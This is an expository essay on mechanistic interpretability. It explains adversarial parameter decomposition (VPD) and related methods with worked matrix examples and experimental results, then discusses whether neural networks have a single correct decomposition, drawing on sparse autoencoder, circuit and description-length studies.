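The obvious way to divide the matrix W = [2, 0; 0, 3], where the semicolon separates the rows, is into two subcomponents. A multiplies the first input by 2 and sends it to the first output, and B multiplies the second input by 3 and sends it to the second output. We can add two more. C multiplies the first input by 4 and sends it to the second output, and D does the same with −4. C and D cancel, so the four still add up to W, and each is a rank-one matrix.

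For the input (1, 0), the matrix gives (2, 0). Here is what happens when we remove some of the subcomponents:

| Removed | Output |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | (2, 0) |
| B | (2, 0) |
| C and D | (2, 0) |
| B, C and D | (2, 0) |
| C only | (2, −4) |
| D only | (2, 4) |
| C and half of D | (2, −2) |

If we test the division only by removing everything that seems unnecessary, we remove B, C and D together, get the right answer, and conclude that A is the only part at work. The division passes this test even though C and D correspond to nothing in the matrix, which never sends the first input to the second output. The division fails if we remove C or D alone. VPD therefore counts a subcomponent as unimportant only if it can be removed in any proportion and in any combination with other unimportant ones.

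By that rule, the input (1, 0) needs three subcomponents (A, C and D), but it needs only one in the simpler division. VPD also penalizes needing more subcomponents, so it will favor the division into A and B.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme way to cheat than cancelling pairs. Somebody could invent a separate component for every text in the training data, built to produce the right output for that text and used only for it, then add one more component so that they all sum to the network's weights. The result is a lookup table that reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly with a single component per text, and somebody could make it without examining how the network works.

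We can see how the rule excludes it by giving the same matrix two inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 1), for which the right outputs are (2, 0) and (2, 3). The lookup table has one component for each:

E = [2 0; 0 0]

F = [1 1; 1.5 1.5]

E alone turns (1, 0) into (2, 0), and F alone turns (1, 1) into (2, 3). With both present, (1, 0) gives (3, 1.5) and (1, 1) gives (4, 3). Each component changes the output for the input that the other handles alone, so neither counts as removable for that input. A and B pass the same test because the first input needs only A, the second needs both, and both inputs still give the right output when both components are present.

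This rule would also let researchers build up an account of a network piece by piece. If one set of subcomponents explains the network's behaviour on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should still work on both. Researchers could then combine explanations of single cases into explanations of whole tasks. Olah's suggestion of starting with tiny portions of a network and extending them depends on something like this, and so does White's defence of studying parts separately. The rule is also relevant to Burnston's worry that a part's context might include whatever all the other parts are doing, because most of that context makes no difference to the parts of a division that satisfies the rule.

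With 10,000 unimportant subcomponents, there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ ways to keep some and remove the rest, even without partial removals, so nobody can check every combination. VPD tests only some of them, and how it chooses them matters a great deal. Suppose a division contains 100 cancelling pairs, each sending +0.4 and −0.4 to the same output. If we reduce each member by a random proportion, most of the errors offset each other, and the total is typically about 1.6. If we remove all the negative members and keep all the positive ones, the error is 40. VPD's predecessor used only random removals, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that this left bad combinations undetected. VPD also searches for the combination that does the most damage, which is why they call the method adversarial.

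An unrestricted search would be too severe a test. In a network with superposition, the circuits that are idle on a given text still add a little noise to the result, and this noise normally averages out. A search that kept only the idle circuits whose noise was positive could ruin the output even when the division is good. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a division, they therefore require the search to use the same removals on every text in a batch, so it can exploit only faults that recur. This suits the uses they have in mind. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology, for example, needs the model to still work on other subjects in general, and can tolerate harm on a rare text.

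### The five losses

VPD turns the four criteria into numbers that training can reduce. In the formulas below, g is the causal importance of a subcomponent at one position. For each subcomponent, s is the sum of gᵖ over all n positions in a batch of texts, where p is an adjustable exponent. N is the number of weights in the matrices.

| Loss | Formula | Weight in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial reconstruction | average change in output under the most damaging removals found | 0.5 |
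| Stochastic reconstruction | average change in output under random removals | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | (1/n) × sum of s over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | (1/n) × sum of s × log₂(1 + s) over all subcomponents | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | (1/N) × sum of the squares of all entries of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The two reconstruction losses enforce mechanistic faithfulness. In each, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a number m, called a mask:

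m = g + (1 − g) × r

The number r lies between 0 and 1, so a subcomponent's mask can take any value from its importance up to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays whole, one with an importance of 0.3 can lose at most 70 percent, and one with an importance of 0 can be removed entirely. r is random for the stochastic loss, while for the adversarial loss the search adjusts it to make the output worse. The change in output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered networks' predictions of the next word. It is zero when the two networks assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different.

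*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) points out that these two losses alone have a trivial solution, in which the importance network gives every subcomponent an importance of 1 and nothing is ever removed. The importance minimality loss prevents this by penalizing every importance above zero. Its exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, which makes it easy to try out different subcomponents. By the end it adds about 0.4, so the loss comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

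Frequency minimality is meant to keep subcomponents simple. Two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix if, for example, they write to the same direction, and the previous loss does not favour separating them. Suppose a subcomponent combines two mechanisms, each needed at 250 of 1,000 positions, with no overlap. Their total importance is 500 whether they are combined or separated. The frequency loss is 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,484, if they are combined and 2 × 250 × log₂ 251, or about 3,986, if they are separated, a small difference but enough to favour separation. Bushnaq and colleagues added this loss after noticing subcomponents with two unrelated roles. They do not claim that it is the best choice, and say that they lack a general measure of how simple a computation is.

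The last loss keeps the remainder small. The remainder makes the sum exact by definition, but it can be a complicated matrix, so a large remainder could contain computation that the method hasn't broken into parts. VPD also gives the remainder an importance of zero everywhere, so the adversarial search may remove it at any time.

Training leaves the original weights unchanged. For each batch of text, the importance network predicts which subcomponents matter, and the program removes some of the others in both ways and compares the resulting outputs with the original network's. The program then adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the total loss, while the search adjusts its removals to increase the damage.

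### A small language model taken apart

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model for the experiment, with four layers and 67 million weights, on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million weights in total, and left out the table that converts words and word fragments into numbers.

They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which the method used 9,972. On average, 205 were important at any one position, about 2 percent of those in use. Many have a recognizable role. One in the second layer's attention weights responds to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to newlines and the ends of texts. To test this more systematically, the researchers showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the odd one. When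 they ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoders.

The more important question is whether the subcomponents do what the network does. The test is the model's loss in predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). A loss of 2.71 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 6.7 percent, and a loss of 3.02 means about 4.9 percent. The table also shows "pretraining compute recovered", which is how far into training the original model was when it performed as well as the altered version.

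| What remains of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
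| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

These results look better when measured by loss than by the amount of training needed to reach that loss. With about 205 subcomponents per position, the altered model's loss is within 0.23 of the original's. But a language model makes most of its progress early, and the original reached that loss after only 12 percent of its training. The explanation is therefore missing part of what the model learned in the remaining 88 percent. The "unimportant" subcomponents also contribute something, because the model does better when random fractions of them remain than when all of them are removed.

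The method's training did not reward good results with only the important subcomponents present. Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding such a reward would easily have produced almost perfect scores, but that those scores would have shown little about the network's own computation. For comparison, they cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10 percent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The two models differ so much that this comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

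The adversarial results are less encouraging. The researchers let the search run for different numbers of steps and measured how far it could push the output by removing only subcomponents that the importance network had called unimportant:

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original output |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that, on a typical prediction, the altered model divides the probability of the tokens the original expected by a little over two. At 3.84 the factor is about 46, and beyond that the output is unrelated to the original's. The division therefore fails the third criterion if we read it literally. Bushnaq and colleagues expected some failure, because the search can exploit noise from idle circuits, but they think a better division could be much more robust. They have no satisfying answer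 to how much robustness is enough, and they do not know whether this division is robust enough for explanations of single texts to combine into larger ones. Combining explanations was the main reason for the criterion, so the experiment leaves a central part of the case unproven.

Even so, the strict test catches errors that an easier one would miss. The researchers looked for the subcomponents that the model needs to close an angle bracket in a short piece of mathematical notation. When they tested candidates by removing everything else, they found a circuit of 14 subcomponents that predicted the bracket correctly. This circuit failed completely once an adversarial search could put back some of what they had removed. A circuit chosen with the adversarial search for a very similar prediction had 162 subcomponents. Researchers who locate circuits by simple removal may therefore be finding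 only their most obvious parts.

A list of subcomponents also does not yet explain how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text, but nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph. In Bechtel and Abrahamsen's terms, the method identifies parts and some of their operations, but leaves much of the organization to be worked out.

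### The comparison with transcoders

When the researchers replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD increased the model's loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. But this comparison favoured VPD, because it had been trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained on the output of each layer. When the researchers retrained the transcoders on the final output as well, the best ones raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

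The remaining difference was in how well the methods worked under unfamiliar conditions. A transcoder in the third layer can receive either the input it would get in the original model or one that contains the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the original inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained one another's errors. Those trained on inputs with errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when given the original inputs. They had apparently learned to compensate for the errors of earlier transcoders, which the original layers don't need to do. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every condition.

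This supports the complaint about replacement models, because a faithful copy of a layer should work whatever surrounds it. It is weaker evidence that VPD has found the network's mechanisms. VPD is trained on many patterns of partial removal, some of which resemble the test conditions, so part of its stability may come from that training. Regardless of training, VPD also differs from replacement models in that its subcomponents are pieces of the original matrices and work through the original neurons, so any combination of them is a network of the same form as the original. Bushnaq and colleagues also report less feature splitting, in which one learned feature breaks into several narrower ones when a method is given room for more features.

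### The cost, and two attempts to reduce it

The researchers wrote in their LessWrong post that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The computation used in this experiment suggests how much work applying it to those models would take. Judging by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, roughly twenty times as many as the matrices it helps to explain. It was trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the language model. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. The subcomponents and the adversarial search required further computation.

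Besides being expensive, the method has some sensitive settings, and the right values vary from model to model. If the penalty for importance is too high, the division collapses and no longer reproduces the output, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Researchers can compare the result with known mechanisms in a toy network, but they have no known mechanisms to compare it with in a large language model.

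*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) proposed decomposing only what a model uses for one kind of input. Running the method on that input alone would not work well, because the subcomponents would be accurate for the directions that occur in it and arbitrary in all others. Removing one could then have unpredictable effects on other inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on two streams of text. On the text they want to explain, the adversarial search can remove the remainder, so the subcomponents must do all the computation themselves. On ordinary text, the remainder is always present and handles whatever the subcomponents don't.

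They tried this on the same four-layer model with CSS, the language that sets how web pages look. The method took about 7 percent of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model consisting of these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On other languages the divergence was 2 or more, and in English the model mostly repeated "the". They also worked on a twelve-layer model with 85 million weights outside its word table, but decomposed only what it uses to complete two short lines of Python code.

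Some networks have several mechanisms that could each perform the same task. Because the method selects the smallest set of parts that reproduces the output, it may keep one mechanism and leave the others in the remainder, where nobody will look for them. To test this, Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network with a deliberate backup, and the method missed many of the duplicate parts. They also found preliminary signs of the problem in the CSS results. The full method may have the same problem, since it also favors small sets. Someone who used such a division to erase dangerous knowledge from a network might remove one copy and leave another.

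The choice of text also affects which parts the method finds. On the two lines of Python, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same lines. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that subcomponents that are always active together in the chosen text can merge into one. This is reasonable for a short explanation of two lines of code, but the number of parts then depends partly on what one wants to explain.

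Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, took a different route in September 2026. VPD judges a matrix in the first layer by its effect on the model's final output, so the information that guides training has to pass back through all the layers in between. Cao and colleagues judge each matrix by its own output instead. For an input x, their method, ASPD, adds up the active components and compares the sum with what the full matrix produces:

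estimated output = sum of g × (v · x) × u over all components

loss = squared difference between the estimated and the actual output

Here g is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Each component must also share its g with a feature of the activations, of the kind a sparse autoencoder finds. This requirement ties each component to something the network represents and reduces the number of ways to divide a weight matrix.

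Because the work is local, the method can handle much larger models. Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion weights. A language model again had to pick out the odd passage, and guessing would give a score of 0.20:

| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
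| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were barely easier to interpret than chance would predict, if at all. This is evidence against the claim that the method is ready to scale, but it isn't decisive. Cao and colleagues trained every method on 2 billion tokens, while VPD had earlier used about 13 billion on a far smaller model. VPD's settings also need adjusting for each new model.

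Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, scales partly because it neither requires the components to add up to the weights nor tests what happens when unimportant components are present in arbitrary combinations. They tried adding both requirements and left them out because the effects were mixed or harmful. But those requirements excluded the cancelling pair and the lookup table. A component that passes ASPD's tests has a recognizable meaning and helps to reproduce the output of its matrix. The same is true of a good transcoder, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Researchers can therefore apply the strict version to small models or a looser one to large models, and nobody has yet shown that a division of a large model satisfies the strict criteria.

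### Whether there are true mechanisms to find

Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all four criteria strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this requires accepting the philosophical claim that such mechanisms exist in networks other than toys. The phrase has a clear meaning for a toy network, because the designer knows how the network works. Nobody has that knowledge of a trained language model, so we can only judge a way of dividing it into parts by criteria that people have chosen.

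They also doubt that the criteria single out one answer. When they reran the method from different random starting points, the subcomponents matched only in part. Incomplete training could explain this, but they suggest that many divisions of a network may be equally simple and equally faithful to what it computes. Neural networks learn well because many settings of their weights solve the same problem, which makes a good solution easy to find, and a finished network may likewise have many good descriptions.

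## The case that a network has many good decompositions

Some researchers doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues call the opposite belief the assumption of the "One True Decomposition". They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models, each suited to a different purpose. A pluralist judges a decomposition by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does, and accepts that several decompositions may do this well.

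The opposite belief is common in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks how best to carve a neural network "at its joints", a phrase that goes back to Plato, who compared good classification to skilful butchery. The phrase suggests that a network, like a carcass, has joints before anyone cuts it.

Some practical hopes that seem to depend on a unique decomposition require only a complete one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions the hope of listing every feature in a model, which might let researchers verify that the model will never lie. If two different lists each covered everything the model does, researchers could use either.

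### Feature splitting and levels

Williams and colleagues argue against holists that mechanisms exist at many levels, and they apply the same point to decomposition. They see no reason to treat a lower level as more real than a higher one.

They think feature splitting may have a similar explanation. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example that other researchers found in 2023. A small sparse autoencoder had one unit for text in base64, a code that writes any computer file as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger one had three: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for stretches that encode ordinary text.

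Many researchers consider splitting a defect, though *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that this is debatable. If the three narrow units together cover what the broad one covered, the two descriptions are compatible, like maps at different scales, and anyone who has the detailed description can work out the broad one.

Two decompositions can also differ because a method has introduced something that is not in the network, like the "blue square" unit in a network that uses colour and shape separately. Or they can be rivals that make incompatible claims about how the network does the same thing. Only rivals count against the idea of one correct decomposition, since decompositions at different scales can all be accurate, and an artefact is a reason to improve the method. All three cases are hard to tell apart at first, because in each one researchers have two lists of parts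 that don't match.

### What a larger autoencoder adds

Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones). They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 units for the same layer of GPT-2 small, and two for a larger model.

To test completeness, they added units from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. A new unit had supplied missing information if the smaller autoencoder then reproduced the network's activations more accurately, and had duplicated existing information if it became less accurate. The larger autoencoders had units of both kinds. The one with 1,536 units had 657 that did not closely resemble any in the one with 768. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 22 percent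 higher than on other text, while the larger one's was 13 percent higher.

A small autoencoder therefore leaves out some features that a large one includes, as well as describing others more coarsely. The two decompositions don't conflict, though, and someone who believes in a single correct list of features could reply that researchers should keep enlarging the autoencoder until nothing is missing.

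The test of atomicity weakens that reply. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one, with 49,152 units, had learned. The second autoencoder described each direction as a combination of more basic ones, using about four on average from a list of 2,304. It broke a unit for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a unit's pieces picked the right unit out of five 73 percent of the time.

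The pieces accounted for 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so they miss much of what distinguishes the units. The experiment also doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the pieces. But the pieces closely resembled the units of a small autoencoder trained directly on the network, which suggests that larger autoencoders partly combine features that smaller ones keep separate.

The penalty for active units encourages such combinations, as with the "blue square" unit. With three colours and three shapes, the penalty favours nine units, one for each pairing, over six that represent colour and shape separately. Enlarging an autoencoder therefore adds both missing features and artefacts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size gives a canonical set of units, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task.

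### The same method from different starting points

People choose an autoencoder's size, so its effect on the result is not very surprising. Paulo and Belrose kept the size fixed and changed only the random numbers from which training starts. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 units, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. An algorithm then paired each unit in one with a unit in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall.

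The measure of similarity was the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A pair of units counted as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 both between the directions they read and between the directions they write. Only 42 percent of the units were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 units, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

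Each run might be finding a different sample from one long list of real features. Some unshared units do look like real features. For instance, a unit in one run responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the unit paired with it in the other run was unrelated to them. But if every run drew from the same limited list, units found by only one run should become rare as the number of runs grows. With nine runs, about 35 percent of an autoencoder's units still appeared in none of the others. The trend also fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs are too few to be sure where the curve ends, but there is no sign in them that the list is nearly complete.

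Some of the disagreement comes from the method. Longer training made the runs more alike, and adding units made them less alike. Runs of an older type of autoencoder agreed more often, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used small autoencoders of that type had found that runs shared more than 90 percent of their units. Agreement that varies this much with the method is a poor measure of how many correct decompositions a network has. According to Paulo and Belrose, the runs disagree because the training problem has many solutions that no small change would improve, and each run stops at a different one.

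VPD, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations, should be less prone to splitting because it requires unimportant parts to be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with room for half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in their main experiment. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 every time, while transcoders used nearly all their available units. (They counted VPD's subcomponents differently here than when they reported 9,972.)

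Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for splitting directly and found that 57 percent of the units in a transcoder with about 4,000 units had more than one close match in a transcoder with 32,000. The figure was 2.7 percent between the smallest and largest VPD divisions. This low figure is weaker evidence against splitting in VPD than it seems, because VPD's subcomponents had few close matches of any kind from one division to another, so few could have had more than one. The steady number of subcomponents is better evidence.

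They then repeated each method from five random starting points. For every part in one run, they found the most similar part in another run and averaged the cosines:

| Parts compared | Average similarity of best match |
| --- | --- |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
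| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| VPD: directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD: directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD: whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD: subcomponents grouped into larger components | 0.32 |
| VPD: whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

VPD's score for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of the directions they read multiplied by the similarity of the directions they write, and 0.52 × 0.48 is about 0.25. Ordinary transcoders are still far more consistent from run to run, but that doesn't make them more accurate, because two runs with the same bias can make the same mistake. The transcoder in Olah's toy case, for example, would probably develop its misleading extra unit every time. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more consistency, but they think it matters less than whether the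 parts do what the network does.

VPD thus finds a similar number of parts each time, but not the same parts. A matrix that passes on two numbers unchanged shows how this can happen. We can divide it into one piece for each number, so that the input (3, 1) becomes (3, 0) plus (0, 1). We can also divide it into a piece that passes on the average of the two numbers and a piece that passes on each number's difference from the average, so that the same input becomes (2, 2) plus (1, −1). All four pieces are rank-one matrices, and each pair adds up to the original matrix. If the network always needs both numbers, both divisions use two pieces every time, and VPD's criteria don't favor either.

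This disagreement disappears if we treat the two pieces as a single part. If VPD's runs differ only in how they divide the same parts, grouping subcomponents into larger components should make the runs agree much more. In the table, grouping raises the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune their grouping method carefully, so a better one might raise the similarity further, but the runs may still have produced rival divisions.

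### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Nobody can examine every possible way to divide a language model into parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough for an almost exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit, meaning any set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then asked which logical operations, such as AND and OR, the neurons in each circuit could be performing. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

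Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places where the network might carry it out. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case. They chose two candidate algorithms. To test whether some neurons held an intermediate result, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 ways to match them to the network.

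As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

Many of these explanations may be compatible. Running a circuit alone shows that it can do the task, but not that the whole network relies on it. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer. Each route alone is a perfect circuit, and so are the two together, but saying that the network has two routes accounts for all three. VPD's stricter test, in which other parts can be restored in any combination, might reject many of the 85. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest requiring an explanation to justify whatever it leaves out.

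XOR is also a very simple task. Apart from some added noise, the network only ever sees four different inputs, so its behaviour rules out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. A language model has to do far more with its weights, which may reduce the number of explanations further. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

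The two algorithms are harder to dismiss than the 85 circuits, because both correctly predicted the results of interventions. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a similar case from published research, in which two teams studied the same model on the same mathematical task. Each team's explanation appeared valid, but the mechanisms they described were inconsistent with each other.

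When two rival explanations predict different results for some experiment, researchers can run it to decide between them. Choosing is harder when the explanations predict the same result for every experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare this case to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, and a pluralist would do the same with explanations of a network. Someone who believes that only one explanation is correct has to choose on grounds other than prediction.

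### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

The obvious reason to prefer one decomposition over another is simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that some properties of an explanation, including simplicity, are signs that it is true. We should therefore believe the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe what such an explanation would be true to. They think every trained network has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealized account of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. An explanation is faithful if it closely matches the network's intermediate steps, layer by layer, and not just its final output.

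A good explanation of a network has to be short as well as faithful. A complete record of the network's arithmetic would match every step, but it would not help anyone understand the network. Choosing among decompositions therefore also requires a way to measure the length of an explanation.

*Evaluating Explanations* discusses three measures: the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down (its description length), and the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures may rank explanations differently. Description length has attracted the most interest as a replacement for counting active units. It has a clear advantage over that count because it can include the bits needed to describe the units themselves, which would make an explanation with a separate component for every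 text very long.

The coloured shapes show how description length works and where it runs into trouble. Each unit's direction is a list of numbers. If there are 768 numbers of 16 bits each, a direction takes 12,288 bits. We have to write down each direction once, and then record which units are active for each object. If we ignore how strongly the units are active, the costs are:

| Description | Directions, written once | Each object |
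| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine units, one for each combination | 110,592 bits | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits |
| Six units, recorded as one colour and one shape | 73,728 bits | log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits |
| Six units, recorded as any two of the six | 73,728 bits | log₂ 15 = 3.91 bits |

If our code allows only objects with one colour and one shape, the six units always give the shorter description. If it allows any two of the six units to be active, it has to distinguish 15 pairs, including impossible ones such as red and blue. Each object then takes 0.74 bits more to describe than with nine units. After about 50,000 objects, these extra bits outweigh the bits saved by describing six directions instead of nine, so the nine units give the shorter description. The choice of code therefore reverses the result for the same network and objects. The code that favours six units relies on its author already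 knowing that colours exclude one another, which is part of what the method was supposed to discover.

There is a mathematical reply to this. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the same result differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. The choice of language therefore doesn't matter when one explanation is shorter than its rival by much more than that amount, as when the rival is a huge lookup table. It can matter when the rivals are similar in length, and no general procedure can find the shortest program. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation.

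Bushnaq and colleagues had to choose a measure of length when they grouped VPD's subcomponents. They wanted a short description of the network's behaviour across a whole dataset, but also short descriptions of what it does on single inputs. A number called α sets how much weight the single inputs get. For two subcomponents that the network needs equally often, merging them shortens the total description if

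α < c / (1 − c) × log₂(k) / 2

Here k is the total number of components, and c is how often the network needs one component of a pair when it needs the other. With 10,000 components, setting α to 1 merges any pair with c above 13 percent, while setting α to 10 raises that threshold to 60 percent. Nothing in the network determines α, so Bushnaq and colleagues had to choose it. They also point out that researchers want a short description of the computation, and that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for it.

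Another of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria, that explanations be hard to vary, also fails to guarantee a single best explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its balance between accuracy and simplicity. Two very different explanations could both meet this standard, because each only has to be at least as good as slight variations of itself.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede much of this. They write that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to use it for. Someone who needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour will want more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. They quote a remark that "there is no such thing as interpreting a neural network", only interpreting it at a given level of precision, and add that people must also decide how to measure precision. This puts them close to the pluralists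 in practice. They can still say there is one underlying account, but they accept that the best approximation to it varies with the purpose.

Description length is therefore more useful for ruling out bad explanations than for choosing among good ones. People have to choose the language and the level of precision, but after that, the network determines which explanations are short and accurate. Pluralism needs a similar constraint, or any decomposition that someone finds helpful would count as good. The standards that Williams and colleagues propose can provide one if researchers apply them to new cases. For example, someone who wants to erase dangerous knowledge from a model could divide its weights twice, from different starting points, and remove the parts that each division associates with that knowledge. If both removals erase the knowledge and leave the model's other abilities intact,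 the differences between the divisions don't matter for this purpose. If only one removal does, the division behind it is the better one for this purpose, even if the other is simpler.

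## How far trained networks come apart into separate parts

A decomposition helps only if people can learn something about the parts by studying them separately, whether a network has one good decomposition or many. Simon's condition for this was near decomposability. In his example of a building, one can check it by comparing how fast heat flows within rooms and between them. A trained network has no such rates, so researchers measure other things.

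Researchers count how many parts the network needs for a given input. They estimate how strongly two parts interact by comparing the damage from removing both with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. They also measure how much of the network's behaviour is lost when they keep only the parts they have identified.

None of these numbers is very informative on its own, because the whole network, treated as a single part, would score perfectly on all three. A few independent parts are also easy to find if the account is allowed to leave out most of what the network does.

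### Neurons, heads and layers

The obvious way to divide a network is into the parts that engineers built in. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how early researchers studied single neurons, following the neuroscience doctrine that the nerve cell is the unit of function. They found that many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, and neuroscientists have found the same in animal neurons.

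*Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022 by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic, showed one way a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five numbers, each standing for a feature, into two and then reconstruct them. Training penalized errors on some features more than on others. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most heavily penalized ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon, with neighbouring arrows 72 degrees apart. A feature that is present alone then gives a reading of 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting a small constant and replacing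 negative numbers with zero removes the false readings.

So training can produce mixed units simply because features are rare. The experiment does not show how much of the mixing in a language model comes from this.

Attention heads don't divide neatly by function either. The best-known kind is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online debate between researchers, participants estimated that a program following only this rule would reproduce just 10 to 20 percent of what such heads contribute to a model's predictions. One head in GPT-2 small fitted its description much better. It lowers the probability of words that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text, and this accounted for 77 percent of its contribution, or 30 to 40 percent when researchers specified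 the mechanism more exactly. *Circuit Tracing* notes that components as large as whole layers play many unrelated roles.

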